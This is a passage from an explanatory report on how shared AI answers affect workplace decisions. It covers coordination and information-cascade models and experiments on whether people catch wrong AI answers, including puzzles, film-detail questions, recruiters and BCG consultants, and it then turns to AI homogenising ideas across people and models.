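Managers may also be able to act on the AI's answer without sharing it. James and Lawler (2007) modified Morris and Shin's model so that the central bank could act on its information directly, and found that publishing the information was then always undesirable. The nearest equivalent in a firm is a manager who can use an AI forecast to adjust a budget herself, without first showing the forecast to the people whose estimates she needs.

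### When an AI answer is a public signal

An answer is fully public, or what economists call common knowledge, only when everyone sees it, knows that the others have seen it, knows that the others know this, and so on. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) illustrates why this matters with Rubinstein's email game. Two people would gain from taking a risky action together under certain conditions, but either would lose by taking it alone. When one of them learns that the conditions are right, their computers start exchanging automatic confirmations, any of which could get lost. In theory, both play safe however many confirmations arrive. Someone who has received no message plays safe, so someone unsure whether their message arrived does too, and the same reasoning applies after every later message.

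Real colleagues are unlikely to reason through so many steps, but the distinction still matters in an office. An AI-written memo that the chair presents at a board meeting is close to common knowledge. If ten employees privately ask the same assistant a question, however, they may all make the same error without knowing that the others consulted it. The correlated-error formula still applies to them, but the AI's answer does much less to coordinate their actions.

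More similar information doesn't always make coordination easier either. *Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) shows this with two depositors who each receive a good, middling or bad signal about a bank's health. In the largest possible run, depositors withdraw unless their signal is good. This can happen only if a depositor with a middling signal thinks the other is likely enough to withdraw too.

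The researchers then make the two signals more correlated by making pairs of good and bad signals less common and pairs of good and middling signals more common. A depositor with a middling signal now thinks the other is more likely to have a good signal and stay. The largest run may therefore no longer be possible, even though the depositors' information has become more alike.

The shared strategies a group can sustain depend on how likely each person thinks it is that others received the same signal. Basak and colleagues prove that when this probability rises for every signal, people can sustain any shared strategy they could before, and possibly new ones. The result applies to both good and bad outcomes, so employees who know they all received the same AI recommendation may find it easier to agree on a sound project or a poor one.

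### Information cascades with a shared AI

People can also follow each other because they think others know something, even if they have no wish to match. In the standard model of an information cascade, people choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the private signals behind them. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) uses the example of financial analysts deciding whether to recommend a stock. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. If the first two recommend buying, the probability that the stock is good rises to 84.5%. The third analyst should then recommend buying even if her own signal is negative, and so should everyone after her, so their choices reveal nothing about their own signals. If analysts follow their own signal whenever the evidence is balanced, the group settles on the wrong answer 15.5% of the time.

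Wang then lets some analysts see one shared AI signal instead of independent ones, and nobody can tell who used the AI. AI users repeat the same signal, which makes a run of identical choices more likely. But later analysts know that a run may contain repetition, so they give it less weight and may rely on their own signals for longer. Which effect is stronger depends on how accurate the AI is and how many analysts use it.

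If the AI is less accurate than the independent signals, AI users start following the crowd before other analysts do, and the AI's signal never becomes public. When more than half of analysts use the AI, wrong cascades are more common than without it. With only a few AI users, the result depends on what people are assumed to do when the evidence is evenly balanced. Wrong cascades become less common if people choose at random and more common if they follow their own signal.

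If the AI is much more accurate (above 84.5% in the example), the group is wrong exactly as often as the AI is. Only an AI user with a negative signal would break a run of recommendations to buy. When one does, everyone learns the AI's signal and follows it. The independent analysts' information then adds nothing to the final outcome, but the group is still right more often than it would be without the AI.

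In between, a more accurate AI can make the group less accurate. When private signals are right 70% of the time and 10% of analysts use the AI, Wang finds two levels of AI accuracy at which a slight improvement raises the chance of a wrong cascade by about three to four percentage points. The AI's accuracy has to rise by another four to five percentage points to undo each increase.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, study a case in which everyone sees the AI's answer and knows the others see it too. Their example is a social media platform that labels news stories as true or false, but an AI assessment at the top of a document going round for approval would work similarly. If the AI is at least as accurate as each person's own impression, the first person should follow it. The second person learns nothing new from that choice, so they should follow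 the AI too, and so should everyone else.

An observer who doesn't realise that people are repeating the AI's answer can become far too confident. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time and people's own impressions are right 70% of the time. If ten people in a row agree with the AI, an observer who treats their answers as independent impressions will put the odds that they are right at about 4,800 to 1. The correct odds are less than 6 to 1, because the only evidence is the AI's answer.

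If people treat the AI as weaker evidence than their own impressions, early users can still correct it. The group then reaches the right answer 89% of the time when the AI is right and 62% of the time when it is wrong, or about 82% of the time overall with an AI that is right 75% of the time. If everyone followed that AI, each person would be making the choice most likely to be right, but the group would lose the benefit of their separate impressions and be right only 75% of the time. Following the AI becomes better for the group once the AI's accuracy passes about 84.5%, or about 96% if blocking a correction to a wrong AI answer is counted as five times as bad as abandoning a right one.

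Lu and colleagues fitted the model to 480 sequences of judgements about news stories from an earlier experiment. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people's own impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time. Fully rational users would always have followed the AI. The average participant gave it about half the weight of their own impression, although a minority gave it enough weight to start a cascade. Participants gave the AI's answer the same weight as 3.5 earlier judgements when they saw it after forming an impression, and 6.1 when they saw it first. Their independence from the AI probably made them less accurate on this task.

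In simulations, Lu and colleagues found that relying too much on a weak AI did more damage than relying too little on a strong one. Giving different users different AI signals helped the group keep learning. A company could try this by using several models, but it would gain little if those models made the same mistakes.

### Which conditions hold inside firms

Only Lu and colleagues fitted their model to people's behaviour, and their data weren't from a workplace. It therefore takes judgement to decide whether a particular firm meets the conditions.

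Approval chains look most like the cascade models. A reviewer often sees that three colleagues have approved a proposal without seeing what each one checked. But colleagues can explain their reasons, which people in these models can't do. If the sales director writes that a retailer is cutting shelf space, later reviewers can use information that only she had. Written reasons help less when the AI wrote them too. A record of who used the AI, and who checked its sources, would help reviewers judge how much independent evidence a series of approvals contains.

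Svensson thought it very unlikely that a central bank's information would be less than an eighth as precise as a private individual's, because central banks spend far more on analysis. Firms can't always assume the same about an AI assistant. An eighth of the precision means errors about 2.8 times as large. An assistant with no access to customer conversations could easily be that much worse than an account manager at predicting whether a client will renew a contract. But it may have better information than anyone in the office about the size of a foreign market, so the same AI memo can improve some decisions and distort others.

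Firms also have some control over how much people want to match each other. If managers penalise a wrong estimate more heavily when it differs from everyone else's, *r* goes up. In the earlier example, lowering *r* from 0.75 to 0.25 would cut the weight on the AI's answer from 50% to 25%. The mean squared error would fall from 0.31 to 0.20, almost as low as it can go with that information. A high *r* may also discourage people from looking for their own information, because they will make less use of what they find.

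When a team needs to work from a single number, its members can still write down their own estimates before anyone circulates the AI's, and then agree on one figure. In the market-entry case, the sales director would have recorded what the retailer told her before she saw the €400 million figure.

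## Experiments on whether people catch wrong AI answers

The harm from unchecked reliance depends on how often people notice that an AI answer is wrong. This is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody records the errors they miss. Experimenters therefore control when the AI is wrong, or choose tasks on which they know it will fail. They can then count how often people accept its errors, and compare the accuracy of people using AI with that of people working without it.

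### Puzzles with planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

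In the first of the three experiments, 121 people solved the puzzles alone. Another 238 had a chat window to OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each puzzle and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. The table shows how this affected their accuracy and gives results from the third experiment, where some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The average for the first experiment is calculated assuming the AI was wrong exactly half the time.

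| | No AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave a wrong answer | Average with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 51% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

Wrong answers from the AI made people do worse than they did alone. But in the first experiment, people did slightly better overall with an AI that was wrong half the time than with no AI (last column). If they behaved the same way whatever the AI's error rate, they would benefit from any AI that was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles.

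This happened because the puzzles are hard. People got more than half of them wrong without help, so the AI had more chances to correct a wrong answer than to replace a right one. People who received pay and feedback solved more puzzles on their own, so by the same calculation they would need an AI that was right about 53% of the time.

Access to the AI also made people more confident. In the first experiment, their average confidence in their answers was 77%, compared with 65.3% among those working alone, and it did not fall significantly when the AI had given them more wrong answers. In the third experiment, which measured confidence after each puzzle, people were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right. An employee's confidence in an AI-assisted figure is therefore weaker evidence that the figure is right than a manager might assume, although more confident answers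 were still somewhat more likely to be right.

### Whether this is surrender

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition, called System 1, and slow deliberation, called System 2. Shaw and Nave add System 3, which is reasoning done by an AI. In their terms, a person keeps deliberating during cognitive offloading but stops in cognitive surrender. They treat automation bias as a set of specific errors, and surrender as a broader habit of depending on the AI's judgement.

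The researchers couldn't observe deliberation directly, so they inferred it from people's answers. They counted it as surrender when someone consulted the AI, got a wrong answer and submitted it, and as offloading when someone rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 participants, 73.2% of the cases in which people consulted a faulty AI were surrender by these definitions, and 19.7% were offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the AI's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

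This measure probably overstates how much surrender there was. The AI's wrong answer was always the most tempting one, so people could think about the puzzle and make the same mistake on their own. In the first experiment, wrong answers from the AI lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, averaged over everyone who could have used it. If the loss fell entirely on the 52.8% of cases in which people opened the chat, accuracy in those cases fell by about 27 points. People adopted about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they consulted, but by this rough estimate only about 27 of those replaced a right answer that they would otherwise have given.

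By the same reasoning, every 100 correct AI answers that people consulted turned about 46 of their wrong answers into right ones. Both estimates assume that the AI had no effect on people who didn't open the chat. The later experiments support this, since people who used the AI once or never scored about the same as people without it.

A rate of 27 in 100 is still high for puzzles that people could check with a little arithmetic, without documents, expertise or a second source.

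In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Time pressure cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the time limit, people who used the AI at least twice reached 71.3% when the AI was right, well above what people without a time limit managed alone, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. These people had chosen to use the AI, so they may have differed from the others. The comparison still suggests why a busy office might come to depend on an AI assistant, since one that is usually right makes up for the lack of time.

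People who trusted AI more, or who scored lower on a short intelligence test, were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking did better when the AI was wrong, mainly because they consulted it less often. These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering someone's trust would make them better at catching wrong answers. It might only make them reject more correct ones.

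### Giving up "I don't know"

Everyone in the puzzle experiments had to give an answer. At work, people can say they don't know, which is often the most useful reply because the manager then knows to find out more before deciding. In the market-entry example, an analyst working alone might have reported that nobody had reliable figures for the country, but she may never discover this if an assistant always gives her a number.

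*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant saw six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could ask an AI for help.

The researchers chose questions about visual details that the AI would get wrong. Online text seldom mentions such details, so a language model trained on it tends to make them up. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. If its answers had been reliable, people who stopped saying "I don't know" would have been sensible to use them, and the experiment could not have distinguished this from a loss of judgement.

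In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The live AI tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers from the same model. In the repeat, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. In the next experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, their average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

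Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the results of the experiment in which they were reminded of these terms before every question. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
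| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With money at stake, people consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when there was none. They also declined a little more often and gave more right answers. But they would still have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people who had no AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but it didn't in any of the three experiments. Money had a similar, small effect with or without the AI.

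In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search results. The share of questions that people declined fell from 35% to 1% without money at stake, and from 39% to 7% with it. These results are close to those in the table, so having to ask for the answer seems to make little difference.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, people can't have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool. The tool was indeed unreliable, but the participants didn't know how badly it did on these questions. Someone who has found chatbots reliable about films has some reason to believe one about a detail such as the colour of a turtle. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered correctly when the researchers tried the questions on them, although all of them failed on the hardest one. A participant who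 trusted the AI may therefore have held a belief that was reasonable in general but wrong in this case. The researchers say that nobody has tested whether people give up saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

The fall in right answers is harder to defend. Without money at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with AI, averaged across the experiments that measured this. If the AI had only filled gaps in their knowledge, this share would not have fallen, so some people must have given up an answer they knew or would have guessed.

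The setting may exaggerate the effect. The basic payment was 30 pence, and the researchers counted blank answers and random typing as declining. Someone who wanted to finish quickly would find it easiest to leave the box empty without AI and to copy the AI's answer when it was available. Part of the change could therefore come from people who never considered what they knew in either case. An employee under pressure to hand something in might also copy the answer, but a professional with a reputation to protect might not.

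### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge applicants for a software job. The AI predicted a score rather than generating text, but the study is some of the best-known evidence that better AI makes people careless.

Each recruiter read 44 applications and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter no AI, an AI that was about 75% accurate, one that was about 85% accurate, or a perfect one, and told them how accurate their AI was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI's help, and then judged 32 without feedback. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

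The table gives his estimates for those 32 applications, adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| Recruiter's AI | Right decisions | Right decisions if they had always followed it | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | n/a | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 85% | 19 |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 100% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which recruiters look closely at an application only if the AI leaves enough doubt. A more precise AI leaves less doubt, so recruiters more often decide that looking closely isn't worth the effort. In the model, recruiters who look closely always make the right decision, so accuracy can fall when a better but still imperfect AI leads them to stop.

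That assumption matters a lot, and his own data contradict it. Recruiters working alone were right only 72.3% of the time, while the AI was right 85% of the time. Dell'Acqua says the same tension would remain in a model where effort improves accuracy without making it perfect. He is right, but careful people would do better than the AI only if they were good at recognising its mistakes.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same figures. The recruiters with the 85% accurate AI lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy by overruling it, so they would have done better to pay less attention. He would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. The results for the recruiters with the perfect AI support his view even more strongly. Dell'Acqua had told them that its recommendations were correct in more than 99% of cases, and they had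 seen this during practice, but they still rejected about 15% of them.

The well-known difference between the two imperfect AIs is also weak. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference came close to statistical significance only on a ten-point score that also reflected recruiters' confidence (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). Dell'Acqua reports that he registered both measures in advance.

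Collins points out that the descriptions of the AIs differed in wording as well as in the accuracy they stated. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the worse one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The wording might have changed the recruiters' behaviour more than the numbers did. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

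The time results are much clearer. Recruiters with the better AI spent nearly 40% less time than those with the worse one, which was 75% accurate, but about the same time as those with no AI. The results therefore don't quite show that the better AI made people less attentive. The worse AI made people work for longer, perhaps because they had to reconcile its recommendation with their own view, though they didn't open noticeably more sections of the applications.

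Accounts of the study sometimes overstate its findings. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". Dell'Acqua estimated that recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those without AI, although the difference was too small to be sure of.

The perfect AI raised the accuracy of less experienced recruiters by 16.8 percentage points and that of more experienced ones by 10.9, because the experienced recruiters relied more on their own judgement. With the 75% accurate AI, only the experienced recruiters clearly improved. Having the most experienced staff review AI output may therefore help an employer when the AI is mediocre but hurt when it is excellent.

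### Consultants and a misleading case

The recruiters' task was narrow, and an AI could do all of it. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied work closer to the market-entry memo. In 2023, when GPT-4 was the most capable model available, they ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus a short course of videos and documents on using it well.

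About half of the consultants worked on 18 linked tasks for launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do these tasks well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. On a scale of 1 to 10, graders gave an average of 4.4 to the answers of consultants working alone, 5.7 to those of consultants with AI and 5.9 to those of consultants with AI and the course. Consultants who had done worse on an earlier task without AI gained the most.

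Part of the rise in quality may come from how fluently the answers are written. Controlling for spelling and grammar mistakes made almost no difference, but fluency involves more than avoiding those mistakes. When product design students with footwear experience graded the shoe ideas for creativity alone, the advantage from AI was 12% to 14%, compared with 30% to 34% in the original grades. This comparison covers one of the 18 tasks, so it doesn't show that the graders overrated the answers to the others.

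The other consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet that looked complete, but a careful reader of the notes would find details that changed what the numbers meant. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4, given the instructions and all the material, would reach the wrong conclusion.

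Consultants working without AI chose the right brand 84.5% of the time. Those using GPT-4 were right 70.6% of the time and finished 18% faster, while those who also took the course were right 60% of the time and finished 30% faster. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this pattern a jagged frontier, meaning that AI can improve work on one task and worsen it on another that looks equally difficult to a professional. The consultants could not reliably tell which kind of task they had, despite their training and their familiarity with this type of case.

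Graders who didn't know the right brand also marked how coherent and persuasive the recommendations were. They gave higher marks to consultants with AI, including those who had chosen the wrong brand. The researchers estimated that a wrong recommendation written with AI scored about 7 out of 10, while a right one written without it scored about 6. Only about 20 of the consultants without AI chose the wrong brand, so the estimates for wrong answers are rough. But a manager who judges a recommendation by how well it is argued could easily prefer the wrong one. The experiment supports the worry about fluency more directly than most studies do, although it measured readers' impressions of the text and not whether they would check it.

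The losses came from a single case that the researchers had built to mislead GPT-4, so they don't show how often consultants meet such cases. If nearly all of a firm's work resembles the shoe tasks, the firm gains a lot from AI. The harm from the exceptions depends on what they are, and one wrong recommendation to a chief executive could outweigh the benefit of many well-written press releases.

### Error rates, tasks and older models

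The AI was wrong half the time in the puzzle experiments and almost always in the film experiments, and the brand case was designed so that the AI would be wrong. No company would keep an assistant that unreliable, so these results, like those of the mammogram experiment, can't be used to estimate how many AI errors people miss in ordinary work.

For example, if people treated a 95% accurate AI as participants treated the one in the first puzzle experiment, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles, compared with 45.8% alone. They would still adopt most of its wrong answers. But the earlier research on automation suggests that people check a consistently accurate system less, so they might catch an even smaller share of its errors. Of the groups here, only the recruiters worked with realistic error rates and knew those rates, and their main problem was rejecting good advice.

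The tasks also differ in how easily people could check the answer. Participants could check a puzzle answer in seconds by adding two prices. The consultants had everything they needed to find the mistake, but they had to read the interview notes closely. People answering the film questions could check the AI only by looking elsewhere, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone did. People accepted wrong answers in all three settings, which makes it less likely that the result comes from one odd type of task. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether people learn an assistant's weak points over months of use, as employees might.

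Newer models would get many of these questions right. GPT-4o gave wrong answers to the puzzles only because of its hidden instructions, and a current model might solve the brand case without help. Better models change which tasks are risky, and they probably make the remaining errors harder to find, because the obvious ones disappear first. But their improvement doesn't show whether people have become better at noticing errors. In the film experiments, which date from 2026, people still followed wrong answers, although many would have had years of experience with chatbots.

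### Testing ways to improve checking

The clearest improvement came from combining pay with feedback. In the third puzzle experiment, participants given both earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had succeeded. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the correct ones (92.2% against 87.6%). Organisations should want this kind of improvement, because a general warning against AI would probably lead people to follow fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

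Wrong AI answers still misled people who received pay and feedback. As the earlier table shows, pay and feedback also helped people who had no AI, and helped them more. When the AI was wrong, people with pay and feedback scored 18.7 percentage points lower than they did alone, while people without them scored 11.7 points lower. Each participant solved only one puzzle without the AI in this experiment, so the difference between these two gaps could be chance, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm from wrong answers.

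Shaw and Nave didn't test pay and feedback separately. The film experiments offered money without feedback, which raised right answers among people with AI by only five to seven percentage points. The BCG consultants had a larger incentive, since their performance could affect their annual bonuses, but many still accepted the wrong brand. Feedback may therefore explain much of the effect in the puzzle experiment, although the tasks are too different to be sure. Organisations will find feedback harder to provide than pay, because somebody has to know the right answer, and a company may wait years to learn whether its estimate of a market was correct.

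Training can make people's answers worse if it teaches the wrong skill. The BCG course improved results on the shoe tasks but appeared to increase errors on the brand case, where consultants who had taken it were about ten percentage points less likely to be right than those who had GPT-4 without the course. The evidence for this difference is only suggestive (p = 0.08). The course taught people to get better output from the AI, and it may have made them more willing to rely on it. The experiment did not test a course on finding errors in AI output.

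The recruiters were told how accurate the AI was, but they still overruled both good systems too often. Giving them a less accurate AI made them work for longer, but they did no better than if they had simply followed it. Dell'Acqua suggests that firms could design AI tools that keep people engaged without necessarily being less accurate, but he didn't test one.

People could also write down their own answer before they see the AI's, though none of these four studies tried it. In the news-story data that Lu and colleagues analysed, people gave the AI's answer much less weight when they had formed an impression first. Answering first would therefore help people whose own judgement is good, such as the consultants, who were usually right on their own, but not the people judging news stories, who were right far less often than the AI.

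Making people request the AI's answer, instead of showing it automatically, looks less promising. In the film experiments, people who had to ask did so for most questions, and they stopped answering "I don't know" almost as completely as people who were shown the answer automatically. Shaw and Nave propose displaying confidence scores or signs of uncertainty next to AI answers, but they didn't test either. Such signals could help only if they show lower confidence when the AI is wrong, and the planted wrong answers in their study were presented as confidently as the right ones.

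## Experiments on whether AI makes ideas and decisions more alike

Employees who accept suggestions from the same AI system may end up with similar ideas, even when every suggestion is good. Researchers look for this homogenisation by comparing whole sets of ideas, because a single memo may look original by itself.

### How researchers measure variety

The most common method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of embeddings, *u* and *v*:

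similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0.

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, define the diversity of a set of ideas as one minus the average similarity between pairs. They give the example of three products for students: an adjustable book holder, a laptop riser and a strap that fixes a water bottle to a backpack. Their embeddings represent each idea with 512 numbers, but suppose two were enough, with the book holder at (4, 3), the riser at (3, 4) and the strap at (4, −3). The book holder and riser have a similarity of (4 × 3 + 3 × 4)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The strap has a similarity of 0.28 to the book holder and 0 to the riser, so the average is 0.41 and diversity is 0.59. If the third idea had been a phone stand at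 (1, 1), diversity would have been 0.02.

Researchers can also sort the texts by main idea and count the ideas, but a simple count can mislead. If eight of ten people recommend entering a market through a distributor, one recommends licensing the brand and one recommends buying a local firm, there are three ideas but little variety. Researchers can correct for this by calculating the effective number of ideas, exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is each idea's share of the answers. It is 1.9 in this example and would be 3 if the three ideas were equally common.

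Researchers measure similarity in decisions by how often people or models choose the same option. But two good analysts will often agree simply because both are right, so studies of AI models often look only at questions that both models got wrong.

### Similar wording and similar thought

Embeddings reflect a text's topic, length and style as well as its ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured this effect by comparing AI answers. Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river or to a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, while answers to unrelated requests had a median of about 0.11. A score of 0.7 may therefore mean only that two people answered the same question.

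To test whether students' ideas and GPT-4's ideas differed in diversity only because of phrasing, Terwiesch and colleagues had an AI rewrite them all in the same style. Between 80% and 90% of the difference in diversity remained, so most of it was in the ideas themselves.

Similarity scores from different studies are hard to compare because each embedding model has its own scale. The students' product ideas had an average similarity of 0.22, even though they all answered the same request. But Terwiesch and colleagues used a different embedding model from Schaeffer and colleagues, so it is more useful to compare groups within the same study.

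### Better stories that are more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment on this question, in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenage and young adult readers. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence starting idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

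Writers who could ask AI for up to five ideas produced stories that readers rated 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful, meaning more suitable for the audience and easier to turn into a book. The gains were largest for writers who had scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand, and small for those who had scored highest.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea raised a story's similarity to the others in its group by 0.9 points, and access to five raised it by 0.7. These increases are small, about a tenth of the range among stories written without AI. Stories written with access to AI ideas were also about 5% closer to the AI's ideas than stories written without AI, which suggests that writers stayed near the starting point they were given.

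Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) found a much larger loss of variety when they reanalysed five brainstorming experiments by Lee and Chung. The original analysis had found that ChatGPT improved people's ideas for everyday problems. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Only 6% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas from people working without it, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity*. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that nine people independently called their toy the "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

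The toy task was the most striking case. Across the five experiments, ChatGPT significantly reduced diversity in 37 of 45 comparisons, though one experiment showed no clear drop. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Axios' *Study* (2025), so the exact figures may not apply to current models. Meincke and colleagues noticed that participants often typed similar requests. Part of the similarity between ideas may therefore come from how people use the tool, which an employer can change more easily than the model.

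By contrast, *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) found that groups' ideas became more diverse when they saw many AI ideas. Participants in the experiment saw examples from earlier participants or ChatGPT before giving their own ideas. Those who saw only earlier participants' ideas converged over time. The researchers suggest that seeing AI ideas may increase variety, while working actively with an AI reduces it. An AI assistant may also narrow the ideas of people who would otherwise have worked alone, but broaden those of a team whose members already copy each other.

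### When less variety is a price worth paying

Companies value varied ideas mainly because variety makes it more likely that at least one will work. Suppose ten employees propose ten different products, each with an independent 10% chance of success. If the company can try them all, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If an AI doubles each proposal's chance but leads all ten employees to the same product, the company's chance falls to 20%, even though each employee has a better proposal. If the employees instead proposed five different products, each with an independent 20% chance, the company's chance would be 67%, slightly higher than the original 65%.

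Terwiesch and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off. In 2021, before generative AI tools were common, 50 MBA students proposed products for college students, priced at $50 or less. The researchers compared 200 of those ideas with 200 from GPT-4, and asked college-age people how likely they were to buy each product. The prompt for half of the GPT-4 ideas included six successful examples from earlier classes.

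| | Students | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of purchase | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the 40 best | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Average novelty rating | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Average similarity of ideas | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 supplied 35 of the 40 best ideas, even though its ideas were much more alike than the students'. Fluent writing doesn't seem to explain this result, because ratings hardly changed when the researchers had an AI rewrite the students' ideas in its own style. However, that may be partly because MBA students are already better than most people at pitching.

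The further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less likely survey respondents were to say they would buy the product. This result may understate the value of variety, because respondents may undervalue unfamiliar products, and they rated each idea without knowing how many competitors might launch something similar. Using AI to generate ideas therefore looks sensible for a company that needs one good, conventional product, but riskier for one that needs to be different from rivals who use the same AI.

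The comparison of variety also favoured the students, because their pool drew on the experience of 50 people while each AI pool came from one model. Terwiesch and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in data from three other research teams, though its size ranged from small to very large.

### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, argues that using different AI products, as employees in different firms often do, preserves little variety. The researchers asked each of 25 models 50 times to "Write a metaphor involving time". They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They also found that a single model's answers to the same request typically had an average similarity above 0.8, and that different models often gave similar answers.

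Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Answers from the same model again had an average similarity of about 0.8. But when the researchers had an AI label what each answer compared time to, they found one dominant idea and many rare ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers and a weaver in 13.6%. In data shared by Jiang's team, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%.

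This correction should give a manager little reassurance, because 85.1% of the answers that gave only one metaphor used the river. If ten people each took one of these answers at random, there would be a 20% chance that all ten got the river. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so that chance would probably be lower for most requests.

Their stronger criticism is that a similarity of 0.8 looks high because Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Almost any coherent set of answers to one request would be more alike than answers to unrelated ones. Among pairs of answers that Schaeffer and colleagues classed as different ideas, 20% to 32% also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so about two to three times as often, so they still show some extra similarity.

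Neither team measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. The river is an old metaphor for time, and people might choose it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from people online but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

### Models that make the same mistakes

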